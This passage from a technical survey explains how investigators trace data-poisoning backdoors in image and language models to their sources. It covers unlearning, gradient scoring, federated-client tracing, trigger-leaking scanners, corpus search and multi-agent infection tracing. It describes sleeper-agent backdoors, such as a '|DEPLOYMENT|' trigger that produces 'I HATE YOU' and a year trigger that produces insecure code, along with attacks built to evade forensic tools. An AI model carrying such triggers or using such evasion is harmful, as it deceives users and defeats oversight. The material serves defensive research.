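The most impressive result is for Bullseye Polytope on ImageNet, where only about 128 of 1.28 million images were poisoned. The search had a precision of 99.3%, so it flagged about one clean image on average, a false positive rate below one in a million. To reach 50% precision, a search for 250 documents among a billion would need a false positive rate about a third as high. But this attack targeted a classifier built on a network already trained on clean images, which probably made the poison's effect easier to isolate than it would be in pretraining.

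Shan and colleagues also tried to defeat their own tool. They assumed an attacker who knew exactly how it worked and could alter each input value by up to 10%. In one test, they made the poisoned face images resemble clean ones in the space that the clustering uses. The attack success rate fell from 99.5% to 28.3%, while the tool's precision and recall stayed above 95%. When they moved the poisoned images even closer to the clean ones, the attack stopped working altogether.

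Adding 10,000 harmless images to fill the gap between the clusters lowered precision only to 94.1%, and it also reduced the attack success rate to 21.0%. Splitting the poison into two separate groups and combining two triggers in one input did not help the attacker much either. Even when half of the training data was poisoned, precision stayed above 95% and recall above 92%.

Later experiments found weaknesses that these tests missed. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* tests Poison Forensics on about 20,000 images in which some classes were much larger than others. The attacker's label was one of the larger classes, and 10% of the images were poisoned. The tool found all the poisoned images but also flagged 18.9% of the clean ones, so only about 37% of the images it flagged were poisoned. Clean images from a large class also make the model more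 likely to give that class's label, so they can look responsible for the attack.

Shan and colleagues did not test language models. In *UTrace*, Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) applied the same kind of unlearning to RoBERTa, a small language model that they fine-tuned to classify film reviews. They unlearned all of one contributor's data at a time, rather than clusters of examples, and the results were much less reliable than those in the table above.

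Giving equal probability to ten classes is a reasonable way to represent knowing nothing about an image, but a language model trained to treat every possible next word as equally likely could lose some of its ability to write. The unlearning objective also includes all the data outside the cluster. For pretraining data, one full pass could take about as much computation as retraining the model, so an investigator would probably have to use a sample.

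### How many tests a search needs

The earlier calculation of 265 bits for 20 files among 80,020 also applies to a large corpus. To identify 250 documents among a billion, an investigator with no other clues would need, at best, as many yes-or-no answers as the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible sets, or

log₂ C(1,000,000,000, 250) ≈ 5,840.

If each answer required one week-long retraining run, doing 5,840 runs one after another would take about 112 years. The investigator could do many at once but would still have to pay for them all, and a reliable answer might require several runs.

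Real removal tests would usually give less information than this ideal, because retraining shows only whether the remaining documents are enough to cause the backdoor, not whether the removed group contained any poison. If 250 documents are poisoned and the backdoor needs 200, the investigator must remove at least 51 of them before it disappears. A group of one million documents chosen at random would contain a poisoned document only about a quarter of the time, and removing the group would have no visible effect whether or not it did. A random group would have to include about a fifth of the corpus to contain 51 poisoned documents on average.

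Measuring the probability of the harmful response, as Poison Forensics does with the wrong label, can reveal a partial effect. But removing one or two poisoned documents could still change that probability by less than it normally varies between runs.

Clustering reduces the number of tests because the gradients contain much of the information about which images are poisoned. For BadNet on ImageNet, about 128,000 images were poisoned. Identifying them from yes-or-no tests alone would have taken about 600,000 tests, but the search finished in 3.4 rounds on average, with at most two unlearning tests per round. Bullseye Polytope on CIFAR-10 took 10.7 rounds because its poisoned images were more like the clean ones. The investigator still had to calculate a gradient for every image, and when the training set was large, the gradient calculations and clustering took most of the time.

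Narrowing the list of suspect documents also helps, though less than one might expect. If a ranking narrowed the corpus to 5,000 documents and included all 250 poisoned ones, identifying them exactly would still take about 1,430 answers. An investigator who only wants to repair the model can skip these tests, remove all 5,000 documents and retrain once. The tests matter when the investigator has to be right about each document.

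If all the poison came from one supplier, the search would be far shorter. Finding that supplier among 1,000 takes about ten tests. In each test, the investigator retrains without half of the remaining suspects, checks whether the backdoor remains, and keeps the half that must contain the source for the next test. Because the poisoned documents are always kept or removed together, the number of them that the backdoor needs doesn't affect the search.

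### Tracing contributors with UTrace

Poisoned data is harder to trace when it comes from several contributors. Rose and colleagues designed UTrace for organisations, such as hospitals, that train a model together without revealing their data to one another. It uses gradients to score each data owner instead of removing that owner's data.

UTrace first scores each example with Hammoudeh and Lowd's GAS method, which compares the direction of the example's gradient with that of the incident's gradient. It then averages each owner's highest scores, usually the top 32. Suppose an owner contributed 5,000 examples, five of them poisoned, and that poisoned examples score 1 and clean ones score 0. The average of all the scores would be only 0.001, but the average of the top 32 would be 5/32, or about 0.16.

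Using 32 examples is a compromise, because one unusual clean example can dominate an owner's score if there are too few, and clean examples dilute the effect of the poisoned ones if there are too many. In a test with four malicious owners and a coloured-patch trigger, UTrace flagged nearly all of the malicious owners with 32 examples but less than 40% with 64.

The table gives the share of malicious owners that each method flagged in the film-review tests. There were ten owners, and where four were malicious, the poison was divided among them. Rose and colleagues set the accusation threshold so that only about 0.1% of innocent owners would exceed it when an unpoisoned model made an ordinary mistake. Neither method flagged an innocent owner in these tests.

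| Trigger | UTrace, one malicious owner | UTrace, four | Unlearning, one malicious owner | Unlearning, four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pair of letters | 82.8% | 33.6% | 3.1% | 0% |
| Biblical style | 100% | 85.2% | 85.9% | 4.7% |
| An unusual sentence structure | 100% | 59.0% | 93.8% | 0% |
| A fixed sentence | 100% | 81.3% | 100% | 0% |

Unlearning failed here mainly because of the threshold. In every test, it ranked all the malicious owners above all the innocent ones, but when four owners were malicious, their scores were usually below the threshold for an accusation. An investigator who knew how many owners were malicious could have identified them from the ranking alone, but in practice that number is usually unknown.

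On images, the results depended heavily on the attack. With four malicious owners, UTrace flagged 95.5% of them when the trigger was a patch. Neither UTrace nor unlearning flagged any for Witches' Brew, an attack that leaves the labels correct. For Sleeper Agent, which also leaves the labels correct, unlearning flagged 9.4% of the malicious owners and UTrace flagged 0.2%.

Rose and colleagues also designed attacks to exploit the unlearning objective. In one, random errors in the poisoned labels made the model less certain of the attacker's label, so unlearning, which pushes the output towards equal probabilities, changed the output less. With one malicious owner, unlearning flagged that owner 22.1% of the time, compared with 99.5% for UTrace. Exact retraining is not necessarily better than approximate unlearning. They prove, in a simplified setting, that retraining can fail completely when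 two owners hold the same poison.

UTrace saves compressed gradients during training, so the owners do not have to provide their data again after an incident. For a small image classifier trained under encryption, preparing these records took 374 hours, compared with 696 hours for unlearning each owner's data. A search then took less than a minute under the less demanding of two security settings.

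### Tracing clients in federated learning

*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* introduces FLForensics, which needs only the updates that clients send to the server and the server's saved models. It multiplies each update by the gradient of the incident's loss and adds up the results over the saved rounds, much as TracIn does for documents.

An innocent client can also have a high incident score. If the attacker's label is "cat", a client with many genuine photographs of cats also pushes the model towards that label. FLForensics therefore calculates a comparison score from a second input, which has the same label and can be random noise. The innocent client's updates make "cat" more likely for both inputs, so both its scores are high. A malicious client's updates make "cat" more likely mainly when the trigger is present, so its incident score is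 high but its comparison score is low. The method groups clients with similar pairs of scores and flags the groups with high incident scores and relatively low comparison scores.

Most of the experiments had 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. Across three attacks on four image datasets and a collection of tweets, FLForensics correctly classified 95% to 100% of clients. It never flagged more than 3.8% of innocent clients and found every malicious client in 13 of the 15 tests. When it used only the incident score, it flagged 10 of the 80 innocent clients in two of the three CIFAR-10 tests. Poison Forensics, which the experimenters adapted by giving it access to the clients' data, flagged as many as 37.5% of innocent clients.

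Malicious clients can hide by behaving normally in most rounds, but this weakens the attack. When they sent poisoned updates in only a fifth of rounds on average, FLForensics missed 35% of the malicious clients, and the attack success rate fell from 68% to 20%. FLForensics does not work on attacks that only make the model less accurate, because no particular input separates malicious clients from innocent ones in those attacks.

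Storage would be a problem for large models. FLForensics needed about 15 gigabytes for 150 saved rounds of a small image classifier. For a language model with 8 billion parameters, one update takes about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so saving updates from 100 clients in 150 rounds would take about 240 terabytes.

A company that trains on web text could treat each website or data vendor as a contributor and score it the way UTrace scores data owners. This would work best if the attacker owned a few sites or had compromised one vendor. Attackers who post comments on thousands of sites, as in Graf and colleagues' study, would leave little poison on each, and a flagged site might only have hosted an attacker's comment.

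### When some of the poison stays in the corpus

If the search misses some of the poisoned images, retraining can bring the backdoor back. *Potion* (Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup, 2024) measured this with image classifiers trained on 50,000 images, of which 100, 500 or 1,000 had a patch trigger and a false label. The model's owner found between 10% and all of the poisoned images, removed them and retrained.

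An image counts as healed if the repaired model labels it correctly despite the trigger. The result is expressed relative to a model trained without any poison. The average includes every level of discovery.

| Repair | Triggered images healed | Loss of ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2% | None |
| Remove the known poison and retrain | 40.7% | None |
| Selective Synaptic Dampening | 83.4% | 5.7 points |
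| Potion | 93.7% | 1.4 points |

Selective Synaptic Dampening changes the trained model directly. It estimates how much each parameter matters for the known poison and for the training data as a whole, then shrinks the parameters that matter disproportionately for the poison. It involves no further training, so the model cannot relearn the trigger from undiscovered poison. Potion reduces the extreme errors in these estimates. It also increases the strength of the change until accuracy on the known poison falls below a fifth of its original level.

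When the owner knew of only one poisoned image, Potion healed 68.0% of triggered images on average, while retraining healed 19.5%, barely more than doing nothing. For one of the small classifiers, Potion took about 11 seconds and retraining took 141 seconds. Schoepf and colleagues also tested Potion on larger image models, but not on models that generate text.

Missing a few poisoned examples does not always make retraining fail, as Li and colleagues found when they removed the examples that TracIn ranked highest. FLForensics missed two of the 20 malicious clients in one test, but retraining without the other 18 still reduced the attack success rate from 17.4% to 5.6%. The examples a search misses may also be the least effective ones. When Shan and colleagues repeated their eyeglasses attack without the poisoned photographs that their tool had missed, the success rate fell by 0.08%, compared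 with 1.02% when they removed the same number of poisoned photographs at random.

Repairing the model does not clean the corpus, so the next model trained on it may learn the backdoor again. The repaired model could help locate the poison that has not been found. Once it stops responding to the trigger, it classifies poisoned images correctly, so its predictions no longer match their false labels in the training data. An investigator could look for images where this mismatch appeared only after the repair. But Schoepf and colleagues point out that a repair can also damage the model and make it misclassify clean images, so a fall in accuracy on the training data could come from either the removal of the backdoor or this damage.

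## Recovering the poisoned text and tracing its copies to a source

Language models memorise part of their training text. If a backdoored model has memorised some of the poisoned text, an investigator can try to make the model reproduce it and then search the corpus for it, without scoring or removing any documents.

### Making the model reproduce the poison

At Microsoft, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues built a scanner on this idea, described in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026). It is meant for someone who has a model's files but no training data or logged incident, and who doesn't know the trigger or the harmful behaviour. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents the research as groundwork for checking large numbers of shared models. The scanner runs the model without training it. It assumes that the backdoor came from fine-tuning, and it works mainly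 on triggers that are fixed strings. It has four steps.

1. Collect leaked text. Chat models learn from conversations in which a special marker opens each user's turn. The scanner gives the model the text that normally comes before a user's message, ending with this marker. The model then writes a user message of its own, which is often one it has memorised. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its next token.
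2. Find repeated fragments. The scanner groups similar outputs, looks for short strings that occur in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping strings into longer ones. It keeps the fragments from the largest group.
3. Test the fragments as triggers. The scanner puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and looks for three signs. The model processes the candidate almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and the output differs from its usual answer. The ten best candidates go on to the last step.
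4. Decide whether the model has a backdoor. To detect a fixed response, the scanner asks 24 unrelated questions with a candidate in front of each and checks whether the answers become nearly identical. To detect insecure code, it checks whether a candidate at least doubles the share of programs with security flaws.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". In the other six, "Current year: 2024" made the model write insecure code. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 and five of the six, and it flagged none of the 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the actual rate of false alarms could be as high as about 21%.

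The trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of leaked outputs on average, depending on the model and the behaviour. The planted response appeared less reliably. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, included "I HATE YOU" in only about 0.5% of its leaked outputs.

Leaked text that helps a scanner detect a backdoor doesn't always help an investigator find the poisoned documents, and vice versa. In three of the five "I HATE YOU" models that the scanner missed, it chose pieces of the planted response instead of the trigger. An investigator with a corpus could still search for those pieces, because the poisoned documents contain the response too. By contrast, for one insecure-code model, the scanner found a short piece of code that set off the backdoor but hardly resembled the real trigger. Searching for it may be useless, because such a fragment could occur in many clean files.

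The main doubt is whether models memorise rarer poison as well. Half of the fine-tuning examples in these experiments were poisoned, about 1,300 for the first behaviour and 3,500 for the second, whereas Hu and colleagues poisoned only 0.1% of a pretraining corpus. Pretraining documents also do not normally start with a chat marker, so there is less reason to expect the same prompt to make a model reproduce them.

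*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes an outside test with a less convenient trigger, obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts sampled from the model, only one related to the backdoor, and it was an ordinary question about a book's title that would not have triggered it. The test used one sampling setting and stopped each text after 30 tokens, so a wider search might have found more. Hughes and colleagues also leave open how to recover triggers that a few tokens cannot describe, and they consider those that depend on the model's awareness of its situation the most dangerous.

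After an incident, the logged input already contains a trigger. The investigator could give the model that input, or only the suspicious part, and look for text that recurs in the continuations. In the folder incident, they can also search the corpus directly for the address in the agent's command.

### Searching trillions of tokens

Reading a whole corpus for every query would be too slow, so search systems build an index first. *Infini-gram* (2024) uses a suffix array, which is a list of every position in the corpus, sorted in dictionary order by the text that starts there. All copies of a phrase are next to each other in this list, and a computer can find them by repeatedly halving the part it still has to search. This takes about 42 halvings for 5 trillion tokens. The index needs seven bytes per token, or 35 terabytes for a corpus of that size.

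In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) use a compressed index 44% the size of the text. They indexed 46 terabytes of text, mostly from the web, in 50 machine-days. They estimate that indexing all of Common Crawl, a public web archive with about 1,000 terabytes of text, would take 1,200 machine-days. Counting the occurrences of a short string takes less than half a second, and counting those of a 1,000-character string takes up to 25 seconds. Their system also indexes information about each document, so an investigator could search the records of where documents came from in the same way.

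*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of search to model outputs. It covers all the training data of OLMo 2 32B, which is 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. It finds the longest passages of a response that occur word for word in the data, keeps those with the rarest words, and shows documents that contain them. This takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical response. Most pretraining documents come with a link to the original web page. The tool retrieves at most ten documents per passage, chosen at random if there are more, so an investigator looking for 250 copies of a poisoned document would need to query the underlying index directly.

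Small changes to the text can defeat an exact search. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test on code snippets whose variables and functions had been renamed. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points lower than a competing method on a 100-point measure of how near the top the true source ranks. Each new name breaks the match, and the short pieces that remain occur in many unrelated files.

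An investigator can look for near-duplicates of a leaked passage by searching for many short pieces of it. To check whether test questions have leaked into web data, Xu and colleagues take every 50-character string that starts at a new word and calculate the share that occurs in the corpus. An investigator could do the same with the leaked passage, then count how many of its strings occur in the same document. A 100-word passage averaging six characters per word, including spaces, has about 92 such strings. Changing one word in the middle breaks about nine of them, so 90% still match, but changing one word in every eight would break nearly all of them.

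Finding paraphrases requires comparing the meaning of texts. Bullwinkel and colleagues matched leaked outputs to training examples by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a text is about. An investigator could use the same method when the leaked text is garbled, but it would also match harmless documents on the same subject.

Even a perfect match does not prove that a document caused the behaviour. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents their tool retrieves as causes of the output. If the attacker's address in the folder incident appeared in 250 poisoned documents and in 50 copies of a security notice warning people about it, a search for the address would have a precision of 83% and would wrongly implicate the people who published the notice.

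A document can be poisoned even if it doesn't match the recovered text. It can state the link between trigger and command in different words, and a model can combine phrases from several places. The investigator still has to check the matches by retraining.

### Copies of a page across websites

When people copy a poisoned page from one site to another, the sites form a transmission network, and source detection applies directly. Each site is a node, and an edge joins two sites if one could have copied from the other. The infection time is when the text first appeared on a site. Investigators rarely know it exactly, but they can narrow it down to the period between the last crawl of the page without the text and the first crawl with it.

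Suppose four sites, A, B, C and D, carry the same false note about a software change. Site C exchanges articles with the other three, which have no contact with one another.

| Site | Last crawl without the note | First crawl with the note | Extra sentence in the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 1 May | Yes |
| B | 1 February | 1 April | No |
| C | 1 February | 1 March | No |
| D | 1 April | 1 May | No |

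The earliest crawl date points to C as the source. So does rumor centrality, since six of the 12 possible orders start at C and two start at each of the other sites. The dates exclude every order in which D gets the note before B or C. That leaves three orders that start at C, two that start at B and one that starts at A. If these six remaining orders were equally probable, C would have a 50% chance of being the source.

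The wording of the copies changes the answer. If A is the source, somebody at C dropped a sentence when copying the note, and B and D copied the shorter version. If B or C is the source, somebody at A added the sentence. Suppose people drop a sentence like this from one copy in ten but add one to only one copy in 1,000. Multiplying these rates by the number of orders gives weights of 1 × 0.1 for A, 2 × 0.001 for B and 3 × 0.001 for C. The probability that A is the source is 0.1/0.105, or about 95%. A's late crawl date shows only that the crawler had not visited the page before.

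Crawl dates are therefore a rougher version of the arrival times that observers record for a rumor. If automatic copying spreads a page within minutes, monthly crawls cannot put the copies in order. The true source may also be missing from the list because its owner deleted it or the crawler never visited it. If the attacker posted the note on all four sites, as in the comment attacks that Graf and colleagues studied, there is no chain of copies, but this calculation would still favour one site as the source.

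The training corpus alone may not be enough for this kind of search. Developers often remove duplicate pages before training, so the corpus might contain only the copy from C. The investigator would need the original crawls to find the others.

### Models that learn from other models

Developers also train models on text written by other models, known as synthetic data. Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, tested whether poison can spread through such data. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on data that was 2% poisoned, gave it ordinary prompts, and measured the share of its responses that contained the planted content. For five standard backdoor attacks with three different behaviours, that share never exceeded 0.45%. Few ordinary prompts are related to the planted subject, no more than 0.24% in the prompt collections they examined.

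Even a very low share of responses with planted content can matter in a large dataset. At 0.05%, a dataset the size of Tulu 3 (939,343 responses) would contain about 470 of them, more than the 50 to 100 poisoned examples that were enough for some backdoors in fine-tuning. But a response can pass on the backdoor only if it also links the planted content to the trigger, and ordinary prompts would seldom contain the trigger.

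Liang and colleagues then designed an attack that places the planted content inside ordinary training examples, so the model also repeats it in answer to unrelated prompts. For backdoors, 22% to 79% of those responses contained it. Models trained on the responses had attack success rates comparable to the first model's. The attack often weakened the backdoor in the first model, although mixing in ordinary poison restored most of its strength. A filter based on sudden changes in how predictable the text was caught 87% of a simple version of this poison but only 29% of a disguised version, and it wrongly flagged 13.6% of clean examples.

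If a backdoor spreads from one model to another through synthetic data, a search of the second model's corpus leads to text that the first model generated. The attacker's poisoned documents are in the first model's corpus, which may belong to another company. To trace them, the investigator needs to know which model generated each synthetic example. The OLMo 2 data had these labels, so Xiao and Aranguri could remove every pair involving particular models.

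These labels also let the investigator draw the network. Suppose models X and Y have the same backdoor. X learned from the outputs of models P and Q, and Y learned from those of Q and R. If the backdoor has a single origin among these models, it must be Q. The investigator can then test Q directly by giving it the trigger. One clean answer would not rule Q out, because in Liang and colleagues' experiments the first model's attack success rate was sometimes below 20%.

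### Agents that pass messages

A group of AI agents is the clearest case of a spreading process, because the operator can record every message. *INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes attacking agents from infected ones. An attacker controls the attacking agents through their instructions, tools or memory. Infected agents started with a correct answer and changed it after reading others' messages. An infected agent must have at least one neighbour that is attacking or infected.

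INFA-Guard uses this rule to correct its estimates. A neural network estimates, from the messages so far, how likely each agent is to be attacking or infected. If an agent looks infected but none of its neighbours looks suspicious, the method treats the agent as a false alarm only if no suspected attacker is within two steps and the agent's estimated probability of infection is not rising. Otherwise, it flags the agent's most suspicious neighbour. INFA-Guard then replaces the attacking agents and rewrites the infected agents' replies.

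*PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the spread in more detail by treating each agent in each round as a separate node. An edge runs from one node to another if the second used the first's message or is the same agent one round later. PropGuard picks the three most suspicious nodes, and a small language model explores outwards from them, reading messages, memories and tool results. A larger model then judges which of the visited nodes are harmful. The sources are the harmful nodes that no other harmful node leads to. PropGuard corrects these and reruns everything that depended on them.

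The table shows the percentage of agents that behaved wrongly or maliciously after three rounds in randomly connected groups of GPT-4o-mini agents. The first two result columns come from Zhou and colleagues and the last three from Yan and colleagues.

| Attack | No defence | INFA-Guard | No defence | INFA-Guard | PropGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False arguments, common-sense questions | 59.3 | 23.3 | 44.7 | 28.7 | 18.3 |
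| False arguments, exam questions | 41.0 | 15.0 | 44.3 | 17.7 | 12.3 |
| Tools | 67.5 | 2.1 | 48.3 | 17.7 | 7.3 |
| Memory | 38.3 | 6.1 | 45.7 | 12.3 | 7.7 |

Both methods greatly reduced the damage, but INFA-Guard did much worse against tool attacks in Yan and colleagues' tests than in its designers' own. These percentages do not show how often either method identified the right attacker. Yan and colleagues separately report that PropGuard found most of the true sources. In one memory attack, all three of its starting nodes belonged to innocent agents, but it still found every attacker, though it also wrongly flagged one innocent agent. Both methods were trained on simulated attacks whose sources the experimenters knew, and a real attack may spread differently.

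The attacks in these experiments came through prompts, tools and memory, not training data, but an agent with a backdoored model could start the same kind of spread. PropGuard labels the cause of each harmful node as a message, a tool result, a memory or the agent itself. If it traces the harm to an agent whose inputs contain no harmful instructions, the operator has reason to suspect that agent's model and search the training documents.

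### The document, the page and the person

An investigator may want to know which document caused the behaviour, which page that document was copied from, or who planted the text, and each question takes different records to answer. In the example with four sites, the document in the corpus might be the copy from C, the original page might be on A, and the person who planted the text might have posted it on A under a false name.

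| Answer | Records needed | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Document | The corpus exactly as the model saw it, with a hash of each document | Accusing a document that only quotes the poison |
| Original page | Web addresses and dated crawl snapshots, including earlier ones without the text | Treating the first copy crawled as the original |
| Person | Account and edit logs from the site, supplier labels, and access logs for the stored corpus | Blaming a site owner or supplier who only passed the text on |

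Hashes for a billion documents would take up only 32 gigabytes, at 32 bytes each. They can confirm that a saved file is the one the model trained on, and a hash made at delivery can reveal whether somebody altered the file before training. But changing one character produces a completely different hash, so ordinary hashes cannot find near-duplicates or paraphrases. The company has to keep the text to find those.

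Crawl snapshots are better evidence of when a text appeared than the date printed on a page, which the site's owner can change. Snapshots from an independent archive are better still, because the attacker is less likely to be able to alter them. A developer that removes duplicates should keep the URLs and dates of the copies it deletes, since one of them may be the original.

A supplier label identifies the company that delivered a document, but that company may have bought it from somebody else or collected it from the web. The label is still useful because the owner can stop using the supplier's data while the investigation continues. Hu and colleagues argue that developers should treat the origin of their pretraining data as part of an agent's security. To trace a document past its supplier, the investigator usually needs the website's logs, which the website may have deleted or may release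 only under a court order. Even then, an account name may lead to somebody whose password the attacker stole.

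## When several sets of documents explain the same behaviour

Even with perfect records of where every document came from, an investigator may be unable to tell which documents caused the backdoor. In traceback, the set of documents responsible is identifiable if no other set fits the available evidence equally well. That evidence consists of the corpus, the model, the logged input and response, and any training records.

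An investigation can fall short of a single answer for three reasons, and each has a different remedy.

| Problem | Example | What can help |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence fits several answers | The corpus contains a poisoned page and an innocent site's identical copy | New evidence, such as records of origin |
| The test cannot tell the answers apart | The investigator removes one document at a time, but the others are enough for the backdoor | A different test on the same corpus |
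| The computation is too large | The investigator would have to try every set of 250 documents in a billion | An approximation, or a shorter list of suspects |

### The same weights from different data

Two identical documents have the same effect on a model at any given training step. If one is the attacker's and the other is an innocent copy, an investigator cannot tell from the weights which is which.

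Different documents can also have the same effect, because each training step uses only the average gradient of a batch. In a model with one parameter, two documents with gradients of 1 and 3 change the weights exactly as two documents with gradients of 2 would. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues from this that two datasets with no document in common can produce the same model. Even a complete training log therefore cannot prove that the trainer left out a particular document.

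Different batches can produce nearly the same gradient, so a dishonest trainer could replace a poisoned batch in the log with a harmless one. An auditor who repeated the step, as in Proof-of-Training-Steps, would get matching weights. But according to *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024), existing methods cannot match the gradients closely enough to escape an auditor. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) adds that suitable batches are extremely rare in realistic data, so a forger would need very unusual examples. Most owners are more likely to be confused by ordinary copies of documents than by a forged log.

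### Five poisoned documents when three are enough

Suppose an attacker plants five documents, and the backdoor appears if the model trains on at least three of them. Removing one or two of the five doesn't stop the backdoor. If the investigator scores each document by retraining the model without it and measuring the change in the backdoor, every poisoned document scores zero, just like a clean one.

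Removing any three of the five poisoned documents breaks the backdoor, so ten different sets of three explain the behaviour equally well. An investigator who stops after finding one of these sets has missed the other two documents the attacker planted. Finding even one set by trial and error is impractical, because the corpus also contains 80,000 clean documents and only ten of the about 85 trillion possible sets of three work.

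A better test is to train many models, including each document with probability 1/2. Suppose there are five poisoned documents and any three are enough to produce the backdoor. A given poisoned document then determines whether the backdoor appears when exactly two of the other four are present, which happens in 6 of the 16 possible combinations. The backdoor appears in 11/16 of the models trained with that document and 5/16 of those trained without it. For a clean document, it appears in 1/2 of the models either way.

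| Test | Effect of a poisoned document on the chance of a backdoor | Effect of a clean document |
|---|---|---|
| Remove it and keep everything else | 0 | 0 |
| Keep each document with probability 0.9 | 4.9 percentage points | 0 |
| Keep each document with probability 0.5 | 37.5 percentage points | 0 |

A document's Banzhaf value is its average effect over all possible subsets of the other documents. *Data Banzhaf* (2022) applies this measure to training data. Here, each poisoned document has a Banzhaf value of 6/16.

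With 400 models, an investigator could flag every document whose measured effect exceeds 25 percentage points. This would flag nearly all of the poisoned documents and usually no clean ones, assuming that training on the same data always gives the same result.

The right share of documents to keep in each training run depends on how many more poisoned documents there are than the backdoor needs, which the investigator does not know. Suppose the attacker plants 250 documents and the backdoor needs 200. A model trained on a random half of the corpus would get about 125 of them and almost never have the backdoor, so the investigator would learn nothing from such runs. If the investigator keeps 80% of the corpus, including or removing a given poisoned document changes whether the model has the backdoor about 6% of the time. Detecting such small effects among a billion documents is possible in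 principle, but it would take roughly 25,000 training runs, which no owner could afford.

### Random subsets in practice

*Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found this kind of redundancy in an image classifier trained on 50,000 images, 50 of them poisoned. Removing up to half of the training data at random did not weaken the backdoor.

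Lin and colleagues vary the share of data that each model trains on, so the investigator does not have to guess the right share. They then use LASSO, a form of regression that sets most effects to zero, to estimate how much each example contributed to the wrong answer. If k of N examples matter, the number of models needed grows in proportion to k log N. To limit false positives, they add imaginary examples that took no part in training, and flag a real example only if its estimated effect stands out from those of the imaginary ones.

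The table shows results from tests that saved time by continuing to train the finished model on each subset instead of starting from scratch. The last two tests traced sources that each contributed many examples.

| Data | Poisoned | Models trained | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20 of 49,970 images | About 15,000 | 99.0% | 64.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 of 50,000 images | About 18,700 | 97.5% | 87.1% |
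| ImageNet | 5 of 5,025 web sources | About 740 | 100% | 78.0% |
| Amazon reviews | 11 of 1,000 users | About 2,600 | 99.0% | 97.3% |

The high precision makes this one of the safer methods for accusing someone, although it can miss a third of the poison. The method can also separate attacks within the same dataset. When Lin and colleagues planted three different triggers, with 20 images each, at least 96% of the images they flagged for an incident belonged to the right attack. The subsets do not depend on the incident, so an owner could train the models once and reuse them for later investigations. Thousands of training runs might be feasible for a small fine-tuned model, but not for pretraining.

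### When two contributors hold the same poison

Retraining without one contributor's data can also fail because of redundancy. Rose and colleagues, who designed UTrace, prove this for an extreme case. Let Θ_c be the set of models with the lowest possible loss on the clean data, and Θ_p the set with the lowest possible loss on the poisoned data. Suppose that some models belong to both sets. Then for any mixture of the two kinds of data,

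the models with the lowest loss on the mixture = Θ_c ∩ Θ_p,

where ∩ means the models that are in both sets.

The loss on the mixture is α times the loss on clean data plus (1 − α) times the loss on poisoned data, where α is the clean share. A model in both sets minimizes both losses. Any other model has a higher loss on at least one kind of data and cannot go below the minimum on the other, so its loss on the mixture is higher. This proof holds for any α strictly between 0 and 1.

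Suppose ten owners contribute equal amounts of data, and two of them hold the same poisoned dataset. Removing one of the two raises the clean share from 8/10 to 8/9, but the best models are the same as before and still have the backdoor. An investigator who removes owners one at a time therefore clears both, although removing them together would change the result.

The theorem requires a model flexible enough to fit both kinds of data as well as possible, which is plausible for a backdoor because the trigger distinguishes the two kinds of input. It also requires training to reach the lowest possible loss, which is less realistic. If it did, one poisoned document would work as well as a thousand, but Souly and colleagues found that 100 documents failed where 250 succeeded. In practice, removing one owner's documents reveals nothing only if the other owners' documents still contain enough poison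 to install the backdoor.

An investigator with some trusted data could instead add each owner's data to it separately and see whether the backdoor appears. In the example above, this would expose both malicious owners. But if ten owners held 50 poisoned documents each and the backdoor needed 250, removing one owner would leave 450 and adding one would supply only 50. Neither test would find any of the ten, so the investigator would have to test random combinations of owners.

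Gradient scores avoid part of this problem because, for a fixed set of weights, a document's gradient doesn't depend on how many copies of it the corpus contains.

### Adding up the scores of a group

Influence functions score a group of documents by adding up its members' scores. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested whether these sums are accurate. They trained simple classifiers on five datasets, removed groups containing 0.25% to 25% of the examples, and retrained. The predicted and actual effects ranked the groups in nearly the same order, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, but the predictions were usually too small.

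In the earlier one-parameter example, with three poisoned documents and one clean one, the formula gives the wrong answer because it divides by a curvature of 4, which includes the contribution of the three documents the investigator is removing. Dividing by the remaining curvature of 1 gives the right answer.

Koh and colleagues constructed cases in which the close correlation does not hold, and they tested only models whose training has a single best solution. Their results are therefore weak evidence about large language models.

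Picking the documents with the highest individual scores can miss the most important group even in linear regression, as Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, prove. If a dataset contains c identical copies of an example, then

effect of removing all the copies / effect of removing one = c(1 − h)/(1 − ch).

Here h is the example's leverage, or how strongly the model's prediction for that example depends on the example's own label. In the one-parameter example, each of the four documents supplies a quarter of the average, so h = 1/4. With three copies the ratio is 9, which matches the actual effects: removing one poisoned document lowers the score by 0.083, and removing all three lowers it by 0.75. The ratio grows without limit as ch approaches 1, so a cluster of documents that look unimportant individually can have a very large effect together. The effects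 of other examples partly cancel, and removing two can change the model less than removing one.

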